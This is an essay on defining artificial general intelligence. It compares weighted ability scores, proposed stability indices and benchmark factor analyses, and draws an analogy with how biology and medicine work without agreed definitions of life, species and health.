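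Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, which a system can reach only by having all ten abilities, so strictly speaking their definition isn't a cluster concept. A model that is far better than any adult at mathematics still gets only 10 points for it, so its mathematics can't make up for a missing memory. Changing the weights would therefore change how far a system seems to be from AGI, but never whether it counts as AGI. However, people quote the partial scores as measures of progress, and anyone who set the bar lower, say at 70%, would turn the definition into a cluster concept. The weights would then help decide which systems count as AGI.

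How the list is divided also affects the weights. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats storage and retrieval as one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, which makes long-term memory worth 20 of the 100 points. If you merge the two, average their scores and weight the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5's score rises from 57% to about 61%.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. They describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage as having a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Aguilera Briones credits them with using a list that they can't rewrite to suit a favoured model, but notes that they still had to decide how to adapt human tests to machines and what memory to allow.

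### What changing the weights does

Reynolds, of Humber Polytechnic and the University of Toronto, replied within days that equal weighting is itself a strong claim, because it implies that speed matters as much as memory. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience.

He proposes to weight each ability by its causal centrality, meaning how much the other abilities depend on it. Ideally one would damage an ability and watch what else got worse, but nobody can ethically do that to people. So he combines two substitutes. One is how strongly the ability goes with general intelligence in human tests (g). The other is a judgement about which abilities lie upstream of others (s). He scales both so that they add up to 1 across the ten abilities, and then

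weight = λg + (1 − λ)s,

with λ between 0.6 and 0.9, so that the human data always count for more. He admits that his human data are correlations and don't measure causal influence directly.

The table below gives Reynolds's illustrative weights, the two published profiles and a profile he made up to explain another part of his proposal. Each ability is scored as a percentage of full marks. He doesn't work out totals for these profiles, but the sums are simple.

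| Ability | Reynolds's weight | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Sample system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 13% | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Reading and writing | 12% | 60 | 100 | 75 |
| Mathematics | 13% | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Reasoning | 14% | 0 | 70 | 85 |
| Working memory | 12% | 20 | 40 | 72 |
| Storage | 7% | 0 | 0 | 45 |
| Retrieval | 7% | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Vision | 8% | 0 | 40 | 68 |
| Hearing | 8% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
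| Speed | 6% | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| **Total, equal weights** | | **27** | **57** | **69.5** |
| **Total, Reynolds's weights** | | **29.8** | **63.9** | **71.3** |

If a contract defined AGI as a score of 70, the sample system would fall short under equal weights but qualify under Reynolds's weights, with the same abilities. A similar change happened in the decathlon, which also combines ten different performances into one score. When new scoring tables came into force in 1985, Daley Thompson's performance at the 1984 Olympics overtook Jürgen Hingsen's from the same summer and became the sole world record.

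The sample system's scores range from 45 to 90, and different weights could give it any total in between. A system that scored between 68 and 72 on everything would get about 70 whatever the weights. The more uneven the profile, the more the total depends on the weights, and actual models have much more uneven profiles than Reynolds's sample.

Reynolds's weights also worsen the problem he raises, that equal weighting lets a system with no long-term storage score too well. A system with no storage loses 10 points under equal weights but only 7 under his, barely more than the 6 it would lose for having no speed. GPT-5, which stores nothing, gains almost seven points when his weights replace the equal ones. His weights have other merits, such as counting reasoning for more than speed, but if missing memory ought to disqualify a system, that requires a rule other than his weights.

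### Abilities that last

Reynolds also objects that Hendrycks and colleagues test a system only once. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems in a new session tomorrow. He therefore adds three indices of stability, each running from 0 to 1.

The profile stability index, pCSI, measures whether a system keeps the same strengths and weaknesses under changed conditions. Evaluators retest the system after a delay, with its search tools switched off, or with the questions reworded, and calculate the correlation r between the old and new profiles. With a single retest, the index is (1 + r)/2. With several, Reynolds averages the correlations first. A system whose scores all halved would still have a pCSI of 1, so he reports the change in its average score separately.

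Even together, these two figures can miss a large loss of ability. If the sample system's reasoning fell from 85 to 30 and nothing else changed, r would be about 0.44 and pCSI about 0.72, just above the 0.7 threshold at which Reynolds counts a profile as preserved. The average score would fall by only 8%, although the system had lost most of the ability that he weights most heavily.

The durable learning index, dCSI, measures how well a system retains what people teach it. Evaluators teach it new facts or procedures, test it immediately, and test it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. The index is the share of the first score that the system retains, averaged over the three later tests. A system that scored 90% immediately and after one day, 45% after three days and 0% after seven would have a dCSI of 0.5.

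The error-decay index, eCSI, measures whether a system improves over several attempts at a task when it gets a little feedback. Suppose its error rate goes from 80% to 50%, back up to 60%, then to 30% and 20%. The system has removed three-quarters of its original errors, which gives a score of 0.75. One-eighth of the total change in its error rate was in the wrong direction, so Reynolds reduces the score by an eighth, to about 0.66.

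Reynolds combines the three indices by multiplying them and taking the cube root, so a low value on one sharply lowers the combined score. A system with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.55, where an ordinary average would give 0.67. A system that retains nothing gets almost zero, however well it does on the other two indices. Missing memory therefore counts at this step, and he suggests that regulators should require high stability as well as a high score.

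But the tests for dCSI closely resemble the storage questions that Hendrycks and colleagues already ask, such as whether a model remembers yesterday's conversation. So Reynolds counts one ability twice, lightly in the score and then so heavily in the stability index that a system can hardly do without it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a cluster in which no single feature is necessary. He could answer that lasting learning is also part of the mechanism that keeps the other abilities together, and that Boyd's account gives mechanisms a special place. Whether it is part of that mechanism is an empirical question. Reynolds hasn't tested any system, and he calls his thresholds illustrative. He does say that he would be wrong about how reasoning depends on learning if models that forget everything after three days handled new reasoning problems just as well as models that remember,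 given equal scores to begin with.

Reynolds makes a related distinction between aids that extend an ability and aids that stand in for a missing one. In his invented example, two systems score 80% on retrieval with all their tools, but without them one drops to 65% and the other to 20%. As a rough rule, he treats a loss of more than 30 points as a sign that the aid was hiding a gap. Astra scored 37 points lower on ARC Prize's games without OpenAI's memory features, which would count as a sign of a hidden gap under this rule. But Astra still scored 62.7% without them, which is hardly a collapse, and Reynolds designed his rule for broader tests than one set of games.

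### Do the abilities rise together?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The pattern has held up across many tests and populations. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that a single statistical dimension typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in people's scores.

Psychologists still disagree about why. Spearman suggested a general mental energy, and Arthur Jensen suggested the speed or efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes, so any two tests share some of them. A more recent theory, mutualism, holds that abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well picks up general knowledge that makes the next book easier. If Thomson's theory or mutualism is correct, Gopnik may be right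 that there is no single thing inside us called general intelligence, but the abilities would still go together. Boyd's account doesn't require a single hidden cause either, and mutualism would work well as its mechanism.

Language models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found that one dimension accounted for about half the variance in the data behind the research group's index of 39 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found 79% across 96 model configurations that had all been tested on the same 12 benchmarks. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the first and last come from principal component analysis, which treats all variance as shared between benchmarks. Factor analysis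 allows for variance specific to each benchmark, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains.

Four of Zhu's benchmarks, including GDPval, imitate paid work, and they didn't form a group separate from the academic ones. So OpenAI's economic standard and Nvidia's examinations might rank today's models in a similar order, even though they measure different things. The best model could still meet one standard and fail the other.

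Some of this agreement arises because new models beat old ones at almost everything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (1 would mean that both put the models in the same order), but warned that such figures are higher when benchmarks cover many years of models. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half the variance in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. Zhu doesn't treat the effect of date as noise, since later models really are better.

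It is also unclear whether there is only one factor. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found one, three or eight, depending partly on the rule used to decide how many to keep. Zhu also tried predicting models' scores on a benchmark from their other results. Several factors predicted slightly better than one with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods that use decision trees. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, also acknowledges that one number can't fully describe what a model can do.

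Krakauer thinks the common factor may already be breaking up. On four benchmarks, the main dimension accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length. But the later group contained only four models, and Zhu's much larger sample, taken in July 2026, still has one dominant dimension, so Krakauer's result is at most weak evidence.

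A model's abilities can be very jagged even if abilities are strongly correlated across models. Suppose the same few pupils at a school come top in every subject except music, which nobody has been taught. A statistician would find a strong common factor in the school's marks, but the music marks would contribute nothing to it because everyone got zero. Similarly, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero for storage, so comparing them would not reveal any relation between storage and their other abilities. Krakauer makes the same point about benchmarks that nearly every model gets right, which no longer provide any evidence of how abilities are related. Factor analysis can show that better models tend to be better at most of what we measure, but not that they have all the abilities a person has.

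New tests can suddenly expose a gap in a model's abilities. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 0.43% and 0.18% on games that people can solve completely. In some replays, a model correctly worked out what an action did but misunderstood the whole game. Astra did much better a few months later, even under Standard conditions, so a gap at one date is poor evidence of a permanent limit. The earlier gap does show that high scores on other tests were a bad guide to performance on these games.

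We routinely rely on people's abilities going together. A firm that hires a lawyer doesn't check whether she will remember her clients' names tomorrow. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that we may be wrong to assume the same of a machine that passes the bar exam. Companies can hide a model's lack of memory by letting it reread a very long record of what happened, which works for a while but doesn't scale to weeks of accumulated experience. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions".

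### What could hold the cluster together in a machine

Epoch AI offers two explanations of why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both.

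Epoch AI's analysis contains a little evidence for the contingent world. The second-largest dimension picked out models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Most of them were versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and the benefits apparently didn't spread automatically to advanced mathematics. This dimension was only borderline significant, though, and Epoch AI doesn't rely on it much.

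There is also evidence that the abilities go together. Early language models learned to predict the next word in ordinary web text, then beat specialised programs at many language tasks without separate training for them. That looks like one ability with many uses. Krakauer suggests that the models' shared design could produce the correlations between abilities, but shared training data could too.

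To tell the two worlds apart, Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual test that developers haven't prepared for and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. ARC Prize's games looked like such a test when models that did well elsewhere scored almost nothing. As Epoch AI foresaw, outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so we can't say whether Astra later did well because it was more capable in general or because OpenAI had trained it on similar puzzles.

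Customer demand might count as a mechanism in Boyd's sense. Breeders keep a high milk yield and a calm temper together in dairy cattle, and nobody thinks the breed is less real for that. If every successful model must write code, read images and answer legal questions, competition could keep those abilities together just as firmly. Reynolds wouldn't accept this, because he looks for the mechanism within a single system and treats schools and markets as background. He also distinguishes stability from mere lack of change. A pocket calculator's abilities stay the same, but it doesn't recover from damage or make up for a weakness, which homeostasis involves.

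What we can infer depends on which of these mechanisms is at work. Competition keeps together the abilities that customers pay for and developers know how to test, but it gives us little reason to expect any others. A mechanism within the system could keep more abilities together. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that most complex tasks use several abilities at once, so a weak one holds back the rest. Reynolds predicts that improving a model's lasting memory will improve its planning and tool use more than its speed or recall of facts. If that happened without separate training in planning and tool use, it would be some of the best evidence yet that machines' abilities depend on one another, as people's seem to.

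## How science uses life, species and health without agreed definitions

Biologists can infer what a tiger's teeth are like from its stripes because tigers belong to one species, yet they have never agreed on what a species is. They haven't agreed on what life is either, and doctors work without an accepted definition of health. Biology and medicine have still done very well. Their success is the best reason to think "AGI" could stay a loose term, but the strength of that reason depends on how these sciences manage without agreed definitions and whether people who talk about AGI could do the same.

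### Life

Most biologists need the word "life" only to identify what they study. A geneticist who breeds fruit flies never has to ask whether they are alive. Carlos Mariscal notes in *Life*, his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that most people ignore the marginal cases. A definition matters mainly to scientists who study those cases because they are looking for life on other planets, trying to make it in a laboratory or a computer, or asking how it began.

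These scientists have many definitions of life to choose from, perhaps thousands by Mariscal's estimate. Critics usually attack a definition by finding a living thing it leaves out or a lifeless thing it includes. For example, a definition based on using energy would include fire, and one based on being organised would include some rock formations.

NASA's working definition, which the biochemist Gerald Joyce formulated in 1994, describes life as "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Mules are sterile, so the definition, read strictly, implies that a mule isn't alive. Viruses evolve rapidly but can copy themselves only inside the cells they infect, so whether they qualify depends on how much help "self-sustaining" allows. Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining 'Life'*, consider the reply that a mule is a "living entity" without being an instance of "life", but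 suspect that the distinction serves only to rescue the definition. They also ask how long a robot on Mars should wait for a microbe to evolve, though they admit that this shows only that the definition is hard to apply, not that it is wrong.

In 2011 the molecular biologist Edward Trifonov sorted the vocabulary of 123 published definitions of life into nine groups and reduced them to "self-reproduction with variations". The physicist Sean Carroll objected in *Do I Not Live?* (2012), a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, that he wouldn't count as alive under this definition because he had no children and planned to have none. He also imagined building an organism as complicated as any animal but unable to reproduce, and thought it would be silly to deny that it was alive. Counting words can show which features people tend to mention when they define life, but not which features a thing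 must have to be alive.

A later survey has a similar limit. In *What Lives?*, Bender, Kofman and colleagues (2025) asked 68 researchers, mostly biologists, computer scientists, physicists and engineers, to define life in about three sentences or explain why nobody can. Three language models then rated how far each pair of answers agreed, from −1 to 1, and the team averaged the ratings and grouped similar answers. The answers varied continuously rather than dividing into sharp camps, and Bender and colleagues conclude that they are different perspectives on one subject. One co-author, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. The ratings compare what the researchers wrote, not how they would classify particular cases, so two researchers with very similar answers could still disagree about whether viruses are alive.

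Cleland and Chyba think it is premature to try to define life. Before chemists had a theory of molecules, anyone defining water could only list its noticeable properties, such as being wet, clear and good for quenching thirst, and had no way to settle which were essential. Alchemists called nitric acid "strong water", and a more careful definition of "water" would not have shown them that it was a different substance. Molecular theory did show this, and it made it easy to say that water is H2O. Cleland and Chyba believe we still lack the theory we need to say what life is.

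Their argument assumes that life is what philosophers call a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature regardless of people's interests, though they don't claim to know that it is. Life could turn out to be like jade, which looked like one stone until chemists found that the name covered two different minerals. If life isn't a natural kind at all, they say, defining it will never be more than a choice about language. Cleland (2012), in *Life without definitions*, adds that all familiar life on Earth amounts to a single example, which may not be typical. She wants scientists to look for more examples without letting a definition guide them.

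Zimmer (2007) quotes a complaint that nobody can find life on Mars without first agreeing on what life is. NASA had already looked without such agreement in 1976, when its two Viking landers added a radioactive nutrient to Martian soil. The soil gave off radioactive gas, as it would if microbes were digesting the nutrient. The head of the biology team later wrote that, taken alone, this result would almost certainly have passed for evidence of life. But another instrument, which was not designed to detect life, heated the soil to test for organic molecules and found none. That largely settled the matter for most scientists. They were relying on an unstated definition, that life is made of organic molecules, and on an instrument that, according to later work, would have missed as many as a million bacterial cells in a gram of soil.

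Viking shows that scientists without an official definition of life can use an unofficial one without examining it. They didn't necessarily overlook life on Mars, since chemical explanations of the gas may well be correct. In 2021 James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and several colleagues proposed a seven-step scale for reporting such results. Researchers start with a possible signal, rule out contamination, show that living things could produce the signal in that environment, rule out known non-biological causes, and go on to independent observations. They can place a discovery on the scale without agreeing on what life is, provided they agree on which signals are worth checking.

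### Machery's dilemma

In *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life* (2012), Edouard Machery argues that scientists should stop trying to define life. He argues that they are trying to define either the everyday concept, which is impossible, or a scientific one, which is pointless.

Machery uses evidence from psychology to argue against defining the everyday concept of life. If people had definitions in their heads, they should take longer to process "murder" than "kill", since murder is killing plus something more. Experiments found no difference. People also recognise typical members of a category, such as robins among birds, faster than unusual ones, such as penguins. A definition can't explain this, because robins and penguins satisfy it equally well. The main psychological theories of concepts disagree about a great deal, but according to Machery none of them implies that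 people sort things by necessary and sufficient conditions. You could reach a definition by discarding the judgements that don't fit, but you could do this in many ways, and each would give you a different definition.

Scientific concepts can have definitions, but Machery objects that there would be too many of them. Researchers who study how life began want a broad definition, because they study things simpler than any cell. Researchers in artificial life, who write programs that copy themselves and compete for computer memory, need a strict one, because otherwise calling their programs alive would mean little. A definition based on evolution is easier to apply in a laboratory, where chemists can watch molecules for months, than with a robot on Mars. No discipline can show that its definition is the correct one without assuming that it, rather than the others, really studies life.

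Combining the rival definitions of life doesn't settle what counts as alive. If a thing must satisfy all of them, the combined definition may cover only what everybody already calls alive. If it has to satisfy only one, the result is another rival definition, and a lax one. A definition might not remove vagueness either. Machery invents the word "flog" for anything blue and square, and a greenish-blue square is still a borderline flog.

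Machery's case against defining the everyday concept of life is strong if a definition has to be a set of strict conditions. His evidence doesn't count against rough descriptions that allow exceptions, and these can still be useful.

Machery's claim that defining life is pointless is harder to defend. Several philosophers reply that definitions of life are tools for research and that scientists can change them as they learn. Machery's own examples support this reply. In one, a group of chemists adopted Joyce's definition and concluded that their self-copying molecules ought to multiply exponentially, since natural selection seemed to require it. They used the definition to decide what to try to make. Machery is sympathetic to letting each field use its own definition, but thinks this concedes his point that there is no way to tell which definition is right. So he and his critics mainly disagree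 about whether a collection of working definitions counts as defining life.

Followers of Cleland and Chyba could also answer that a good theory might unite the disciplines, as molecular theory did for water. Machery doubts this, because there is often more than one useful way to classify things in nature. Biologists have tested his doubt on a large scale with species.

### Species

Biologists use the word "species" to count, name and compare organisms. When a field guide says that a bird is a song thrush, the reader can expect it to sing, nest and feed like other song thrushes. But in 1997 Richard Mayden listed more than twenty concepts of species, and others have added to the list since.

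The biologist Ernst Mayr gave the best-known definition of a species, a group of populations whose members can interbreed with one another but are reproductively isolated from other groups. This works well for most birds but badly for oaks, which often hybridise, and it doesn't apply to organisms that reproduce without sex. An ecological concept groups organisms that share a way of living in their environment. Some phylogenetic concepts, which are based on ancestry, define a species as the smallest group of related organisms that you can tell apart by some inherited feature.

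The choice of species concept changes how many species biologists count. In 2004, Paul-Michael Agapow and colleagues compared classifications of the same organisms made with and without a phylogenetic concept. The phylogenetic classifications contained 48% more species. Dividing the same organisms among more species gives each one a smaller population and range, so more of them look endangered.

Marc Ereshefsky argued in *Eliminative Pluralism* (1992) that biologists should therefore drop the general term. His argument runs roughly as follows:

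1. Interbreeding, selection by the environment and common descent each produce real groups of organisms.
2. These groups often don't coincide, so one organism can belong to different groups under different concepts.
3. The different kinds of group have no feature in common that would make them all one kind of thing.
4. Using one word for all of them therefore suggests a unity that doesn't exist.
5. So biologists should speak of biospecies, ecospecies and phylospecies instead.

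In *Species Pluralism Does Not Imply Species Eliminativism* (2003), Ingo Brigandt replied that biologists do need several species concepts, but that the general one is still useful. Roughly, biologists use "species" for groups that they presume belong together for some underlying reason, often before they know what the reason is. A biologist who finds two kinds of beetle on a mountain can ask whether they are separate species before finding out whether interbreeding or ecology explains the difference. With only Ereshefsky's three terms, she would have to choose an explanation before starting.

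Brigandt's reply works only if the search usually finds something. If nobody ever found a reason why the beetles belong together, biologists using the general term would be promising an explanation that never came. Ereshefsky later softened his view. In *Darwin's Solution to the Species Problem* (2010), he still doubted that all species have something in common, but he thought biologists had practical reasons to keep the word, as Darwin did.

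Kevin de Queiroz proposed another way to resolve the disagreement, most fully in 2007. He thinks many of the rival concepts agree that a species is a lineage of connected populations that evolves separately from others, and disagree on how to detect one. When a population splits in two, the halves may begin to look different, stop interbreeding or take up different ways of living, and these changes can come in any order over a long time. De Queiroz treats each change as evidence that a lineage has separated, but requires none of them. Similarly, a couple who separate may stop sharing a bed, divide their money, move apart and finally divorce, and friends who go by different events will give different dates for the end of the marriage.

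That leaves open how separate a lineage must be, so some vagueness remains. But it gives biologists a specific question to disagree about, and a reason to expect less disagreement as two lineages diverge.

Conservation law operates without an agreed definition of species. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 doesn't say what a species is, but it says that the term includes any subspecies of animal or plant and any distinct population of a vertebrate species that interbreeds when mature. Officials can therefore protect the winter run of Chinook salmon in the Sacramento River, which isn't considered a separate species. Since 1996 the responsible agencies have had written tests for whether a population is discrete and important enough to qualify. Sometimes officials still need to know whether a particular animal is a species. When people disputed whether the red wolf was a species or a hybrid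 of other canids, Congress asked for an expert study, and in 2019 a committee of the National Academies concluded that it was a species.

Working without an agreed definition of species has drawbacks. Geneticists argued in 2001 that Africa's forest and savanna elephants were separate species. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the world's list of threatened species, still assessed them together until 2021, partly because of concern about what would happen to hybrids. It had listed African elephants as "vulnerable", but in 2021 it listed savanna elephants as "endangered" and forest elephants as "critically endangered".

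### Health

Health is the goal of medicine. Governments have health ministries and budgets, and people wish one another good health, without knowing exactly where health begins.

Health, unlike life and species, has an official definition. The World Health Organization's 1946 constitution calls it a state of "complete physical, mental and social well-being". Richard Smith, a former editor of the British Medical Journal, remarked that this would leave most of us unhealthy most of the time. In 2011, Machteld Huber and colleagues objected that it classes nearly everyone as a patient and doesn't allow for people who live well with a chronic disease. They proposed defining health as the ability to adapt and manage one's own life. The WHO has kept its wording, and hospitals treat patients without using either definition.

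In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), the philosopher Christopher Boorse tried to keep values out of the definition of health by defining it as normal functioning. On his account, a person is healthy if every part of the body contributes to survival and reproduction at least about as well as is typical for people of the same age and sex. An eighty-year-old whose heart is slower than a student's can therefore be healthy. Elselijn Kingma asked why age and sex should be the right groups for comparison. A damaged liver is typical among heavy drinkers. Boorse would want to call it unhealthy, but his statistics alone don't explain why heavy drinkers shouldn't be a comparison group.

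Psychiatrists have done harm by letting values influence medical judgements without noticing. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. During the dispute over that classification, Robert Spitzer, who drafted the change, proposed that a mental disorder must usually cause distress or impair the ability to function. This better definition helped correct the mistake, so defining terms is sometimes useful.

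Andrew Schroeder suggested in *Rethinking Health: Healthy or Healthier Than?* (2013) that philosophers should begin with the relation "healthier than" instead of trying to define the state of being healthy. We understand "tall" through "taller than", and can rank two people by height without deciding where tallness begins. Similarly, a doctor can know that you are healthier than you were last week without having a threshold for health. Whether to call you healthy then depends on the standard we choose for the purpose, and an insurer and a football club may choose different ones. Some comparisons remain difficult. To judge whether a deaf man is healthier than a woman with mild asthma, somebody has to decide how much hearing and breathing each matter.

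Most doctors work with narrower terms than "health", defined by numerical cut-offs. In November 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the cut-off for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80 (the first figure is the pressure as the heart beats, the second the pressure between beats). Paul Muntner and colleagues applied both cut-offs to the same national survey data. About 32% of American adults had high blood pressure under the old cut-off and about 46% under the new one, so the change in definition alone added some 31 million people.

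The change caused much less confusion than you might expect. The guideline advised most of the newly diagnosed to improve their diet and exercise, so the share of adults for whom it recommended drugs rose only from about 34% to 36%. European cardiologists kept 140/90, and the American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the new figure. A reading of 135/85 therefore counted as high blood pressure under the new American guideline but not under the European one. Doctors could still see which cut-off a colleague was using and apply the other one, because the reading itself was the same. They argued about whether treating milder cases would prevent enough heart attacks and strokes to justify the side effects, and they could use evidence from trials without first agreeing on what health is.

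### The argument from analogy

Someone who wants to keep "AGI" as a loose term can now argue like this:

1. "Life", "species" and "health" have no agreed definitions.
2. The sciences that use these words do well, and dropping the words or waiting for definitions would have made them do worse.
3. They do well because the loose word marks out a subject, while narrower terms and thresholds do the exact work.
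4. "AGI" resembles these words in whatever makes that arrangement succeed.
5. Therefore people can reasonably keep "AGI" without an agreed definition.

The history of "life", "species" and "health" broadly supports the first three premises, with a few failures such as Viking and the elephants. But these examples are selective, because all three words survived. Scientists have abandoned others, such as "dropsy", and a sample of those would make loose terms look much worse. The analogy therefore shows only that some loose terms do well, not that they usually do, and its relevance to "AGI" depends on whether "AGI" resembles the words that survived.

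Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, though they don't mention biology. They argue that current AI systems are generally intelligent. They admit that no sharp test exists and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they say we can still recognise clear examples, such as that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't. The philosopher Edward Feser, replying in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), insists that we must first settle what intelligence is. Chen and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point, because biologists could never have started work if they had needed to settle their definitions first.

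However, the sciences had agreed examples, which are better than a definition. Long before anyone studied cells, people agreed that dogs and oaks were alive and stones weren't. Machery expects any serious definition of life to get such cases right. For AGI, the only positive example that nearly everyone accepts is the human being. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Kenny Easwaran pointed out that Chen and colleagues simply set aside the view that no one, human or machine, has general intelligence.

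Astrobiology gives only limited support for keeping the term "AGI". Defenders of the term can reasonably point out that astrobiologists also have only one example to work from, life on Earth, and still manage to run a science. But biologists have had trouble extending the word "life" from this familiar case to strange ones. They had to decide which features of Earth life matter and which are accidents, and when they looked for life on Mars they relied on an assumption that nobody had examined.

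Chen and colleagues have the same trouble with humans. They start from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics say that such a system would need a body, Chen and colleagues reply that this is a bias towards humans. The philosopher Daniel Story objected in the same discussion that their own starting point would then be biased towards humans too. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, thinks they have chosen the wrong feature. He argues that what matters is whether a system produces its answers in something like the way we do, because a giant table listing a suitable answer to every possible question would behave perfectly and understand nothing. He compares this to buying fruit, where a glance is usually enough to tell you that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that people in the neighbourhood have been making convincing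 fakes.

The rival definitions in biology also overlap more than those of AGI do. Mules and viruses are awkward cases, but nearly everything else a biologist meets is easy to classify. None of the definitions of AGI counts a spam filter, and all of them would presumably count a machine that did everything people do, quickly and unaided. But when Aguilera Briones tested the definitions, they conflicted about the systems in between, which are the ones everyone wants to classify. In 2023, for example, researchers at Microsoft claimed to see "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Aguilera Briones observes that people largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether that was general intelligence.

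This disagreement could be temporary. De Queiroz expects biologists to disagree about two lineages that have only just begun to separate, and to agree once the lineages are far apart. If the abilities of machines keep improving together, the definitions of AGI may likewise agree about some later system, and the dispute over Astra will look like a dispute about exactly when AGI arrived. But de Queiroz's explanation for the eventual agreement is that his criteria all track one event, the splitting of a lineage, and nobody has yet shown that the definitions of AGI track a single thing. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post answering Chen and colleagues, calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities, so that the answer to their question is yes in one sense and no in another. If that is right, more capable machines might bring agreement only by satisfying every definition separately.

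Critics also say that people profit from judgments about what counts as AGI, whereas nobody profits from deciding whether a virus is alive. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many of the definitions come from the companies that sell the models, and that a company's definition tends to favor whatever its own model does best. It cites Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who has speculated that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI and noted that Claude codes about as well as the company's best engineers.

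But people do have a financial stake in how medicine and conservation classify things. A landowner may lose a building permit because a bird on his land is classed as a separate subspecies. Drug companies gain customers when a panel lowers the cut-off for diagnosing a disease. In 2013, Ray Moynihan and colleagues reported on 16 publications in which expert panels had recently reviewed the definitions of common diseases. Ten proposed widening a definition and one proposed narrowing it. Among panels that disclosed their interests, an average of 75% of members had ties to industry.

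Money is involved in defining both health and AGI, but the two differ in who decides and on what evidence. A company that sells blood-pressure pills can't announce on its own that 120/70 is a disease. It has to persuade a panel, whose members usually disclose their interests, and other panels can refuse to follow, as the American family doctors did. Machery's researchers in artificial life needed a demanding definition because their colleagues would have laughed at one that was easy to meet. Jensen Huang faced no such check when he announced that AGI had arrived, and he needed nobody's agreement.

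As it stands, the analogy supports keeping "AGI" as the name of a research area, which doesn't require deciding whether a particular machine qualifies. It gives much weaker support to using the word to make such decisions. Biologists and doctors seldom use their loosely defined terms that way, and when they must, as with the red wolf, they set up a procedure for the case.

### An umbrella term with separate thresholds

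The obvious way to copy medicine would be to keep "AGI" as an umbrella term for the whole subject and make exact claims only about named thresholds beneath it, each with its own measure, conditions and date. A company could then announce that its model matches professionals on 70% of the assignments in GDPval, or can work for a week without help, without saying whether that makes it AGI.

Chen and colleagues propose something of this shape. According to an account by Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, they describe three levels of increasingly demanding evidence:

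- The Turing-test level takes basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level takes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level takes revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They think the best language models have reached the first two levels. They also say that general intelligence doesn't require the third, which few humans reach.

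These levels are less exact than a cut-off for blood pressure. A gold medal is easy to check, but "competent" practical reasoning is nearly as open to dispute as general intelligence. Chen and colleagues also draw a conclusion about the umbrella term, that machines now have general intelligence, and this is the conclusion that makes news. A cardiologist who finds a reading of 135/85 doesn't need to decide whether the patient is unhealthy, and the treatment would be the same either way. *Turing cycles* points out that Chen and colleagues also slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people associate with superintelligence and robots from films.

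Thresholds don't stop ordinary people from drawing the broad conclusion either. In 1978 Brian Haynes and colleagues reported that Canadian steelworkers' absence through illness rose by about 80% after a screening programme told them they had high blood pressure, whether or not they started treatment. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a narrow diagnosis had apparently led men who felt well to think of themselves as sick. Someone who reads that a model has passed the "expert level" of AGI may draw a similarly broad conclusion.

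Two features of the blood-pressure cut-off would be worth copying. First, it sits on a scale that exists independently of it, so people who reject the cut-off can still use the reading. Second, it exists because doctors use it to decide when to treat or advise patients, which gives people a way to argue that it is in the wrong place. Many proposed thresholds for AGI lack the second feature. Nothing in particular follows when a system goes from 69% to 70%, so there is little reason to choose 70% except that it is a round number. A hospital that wanted a system to work night shifts without supervision would have a reason to choose one error rate over another as its threshold, and that threshold would mean something even to people who never use the word "AGI".

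Schroeder's approach to health suggests an even looser way to use "AGI", in which we would compare systems instead of setting a threshold. Astra is better than GPT-5 at almost everything anyone has measured, whether or not either counts as AGI. But two systems with different strengths could be as hard to rank as the deaf man and the woman with asthma, and a buyer would still have to ask which abilities she needs.

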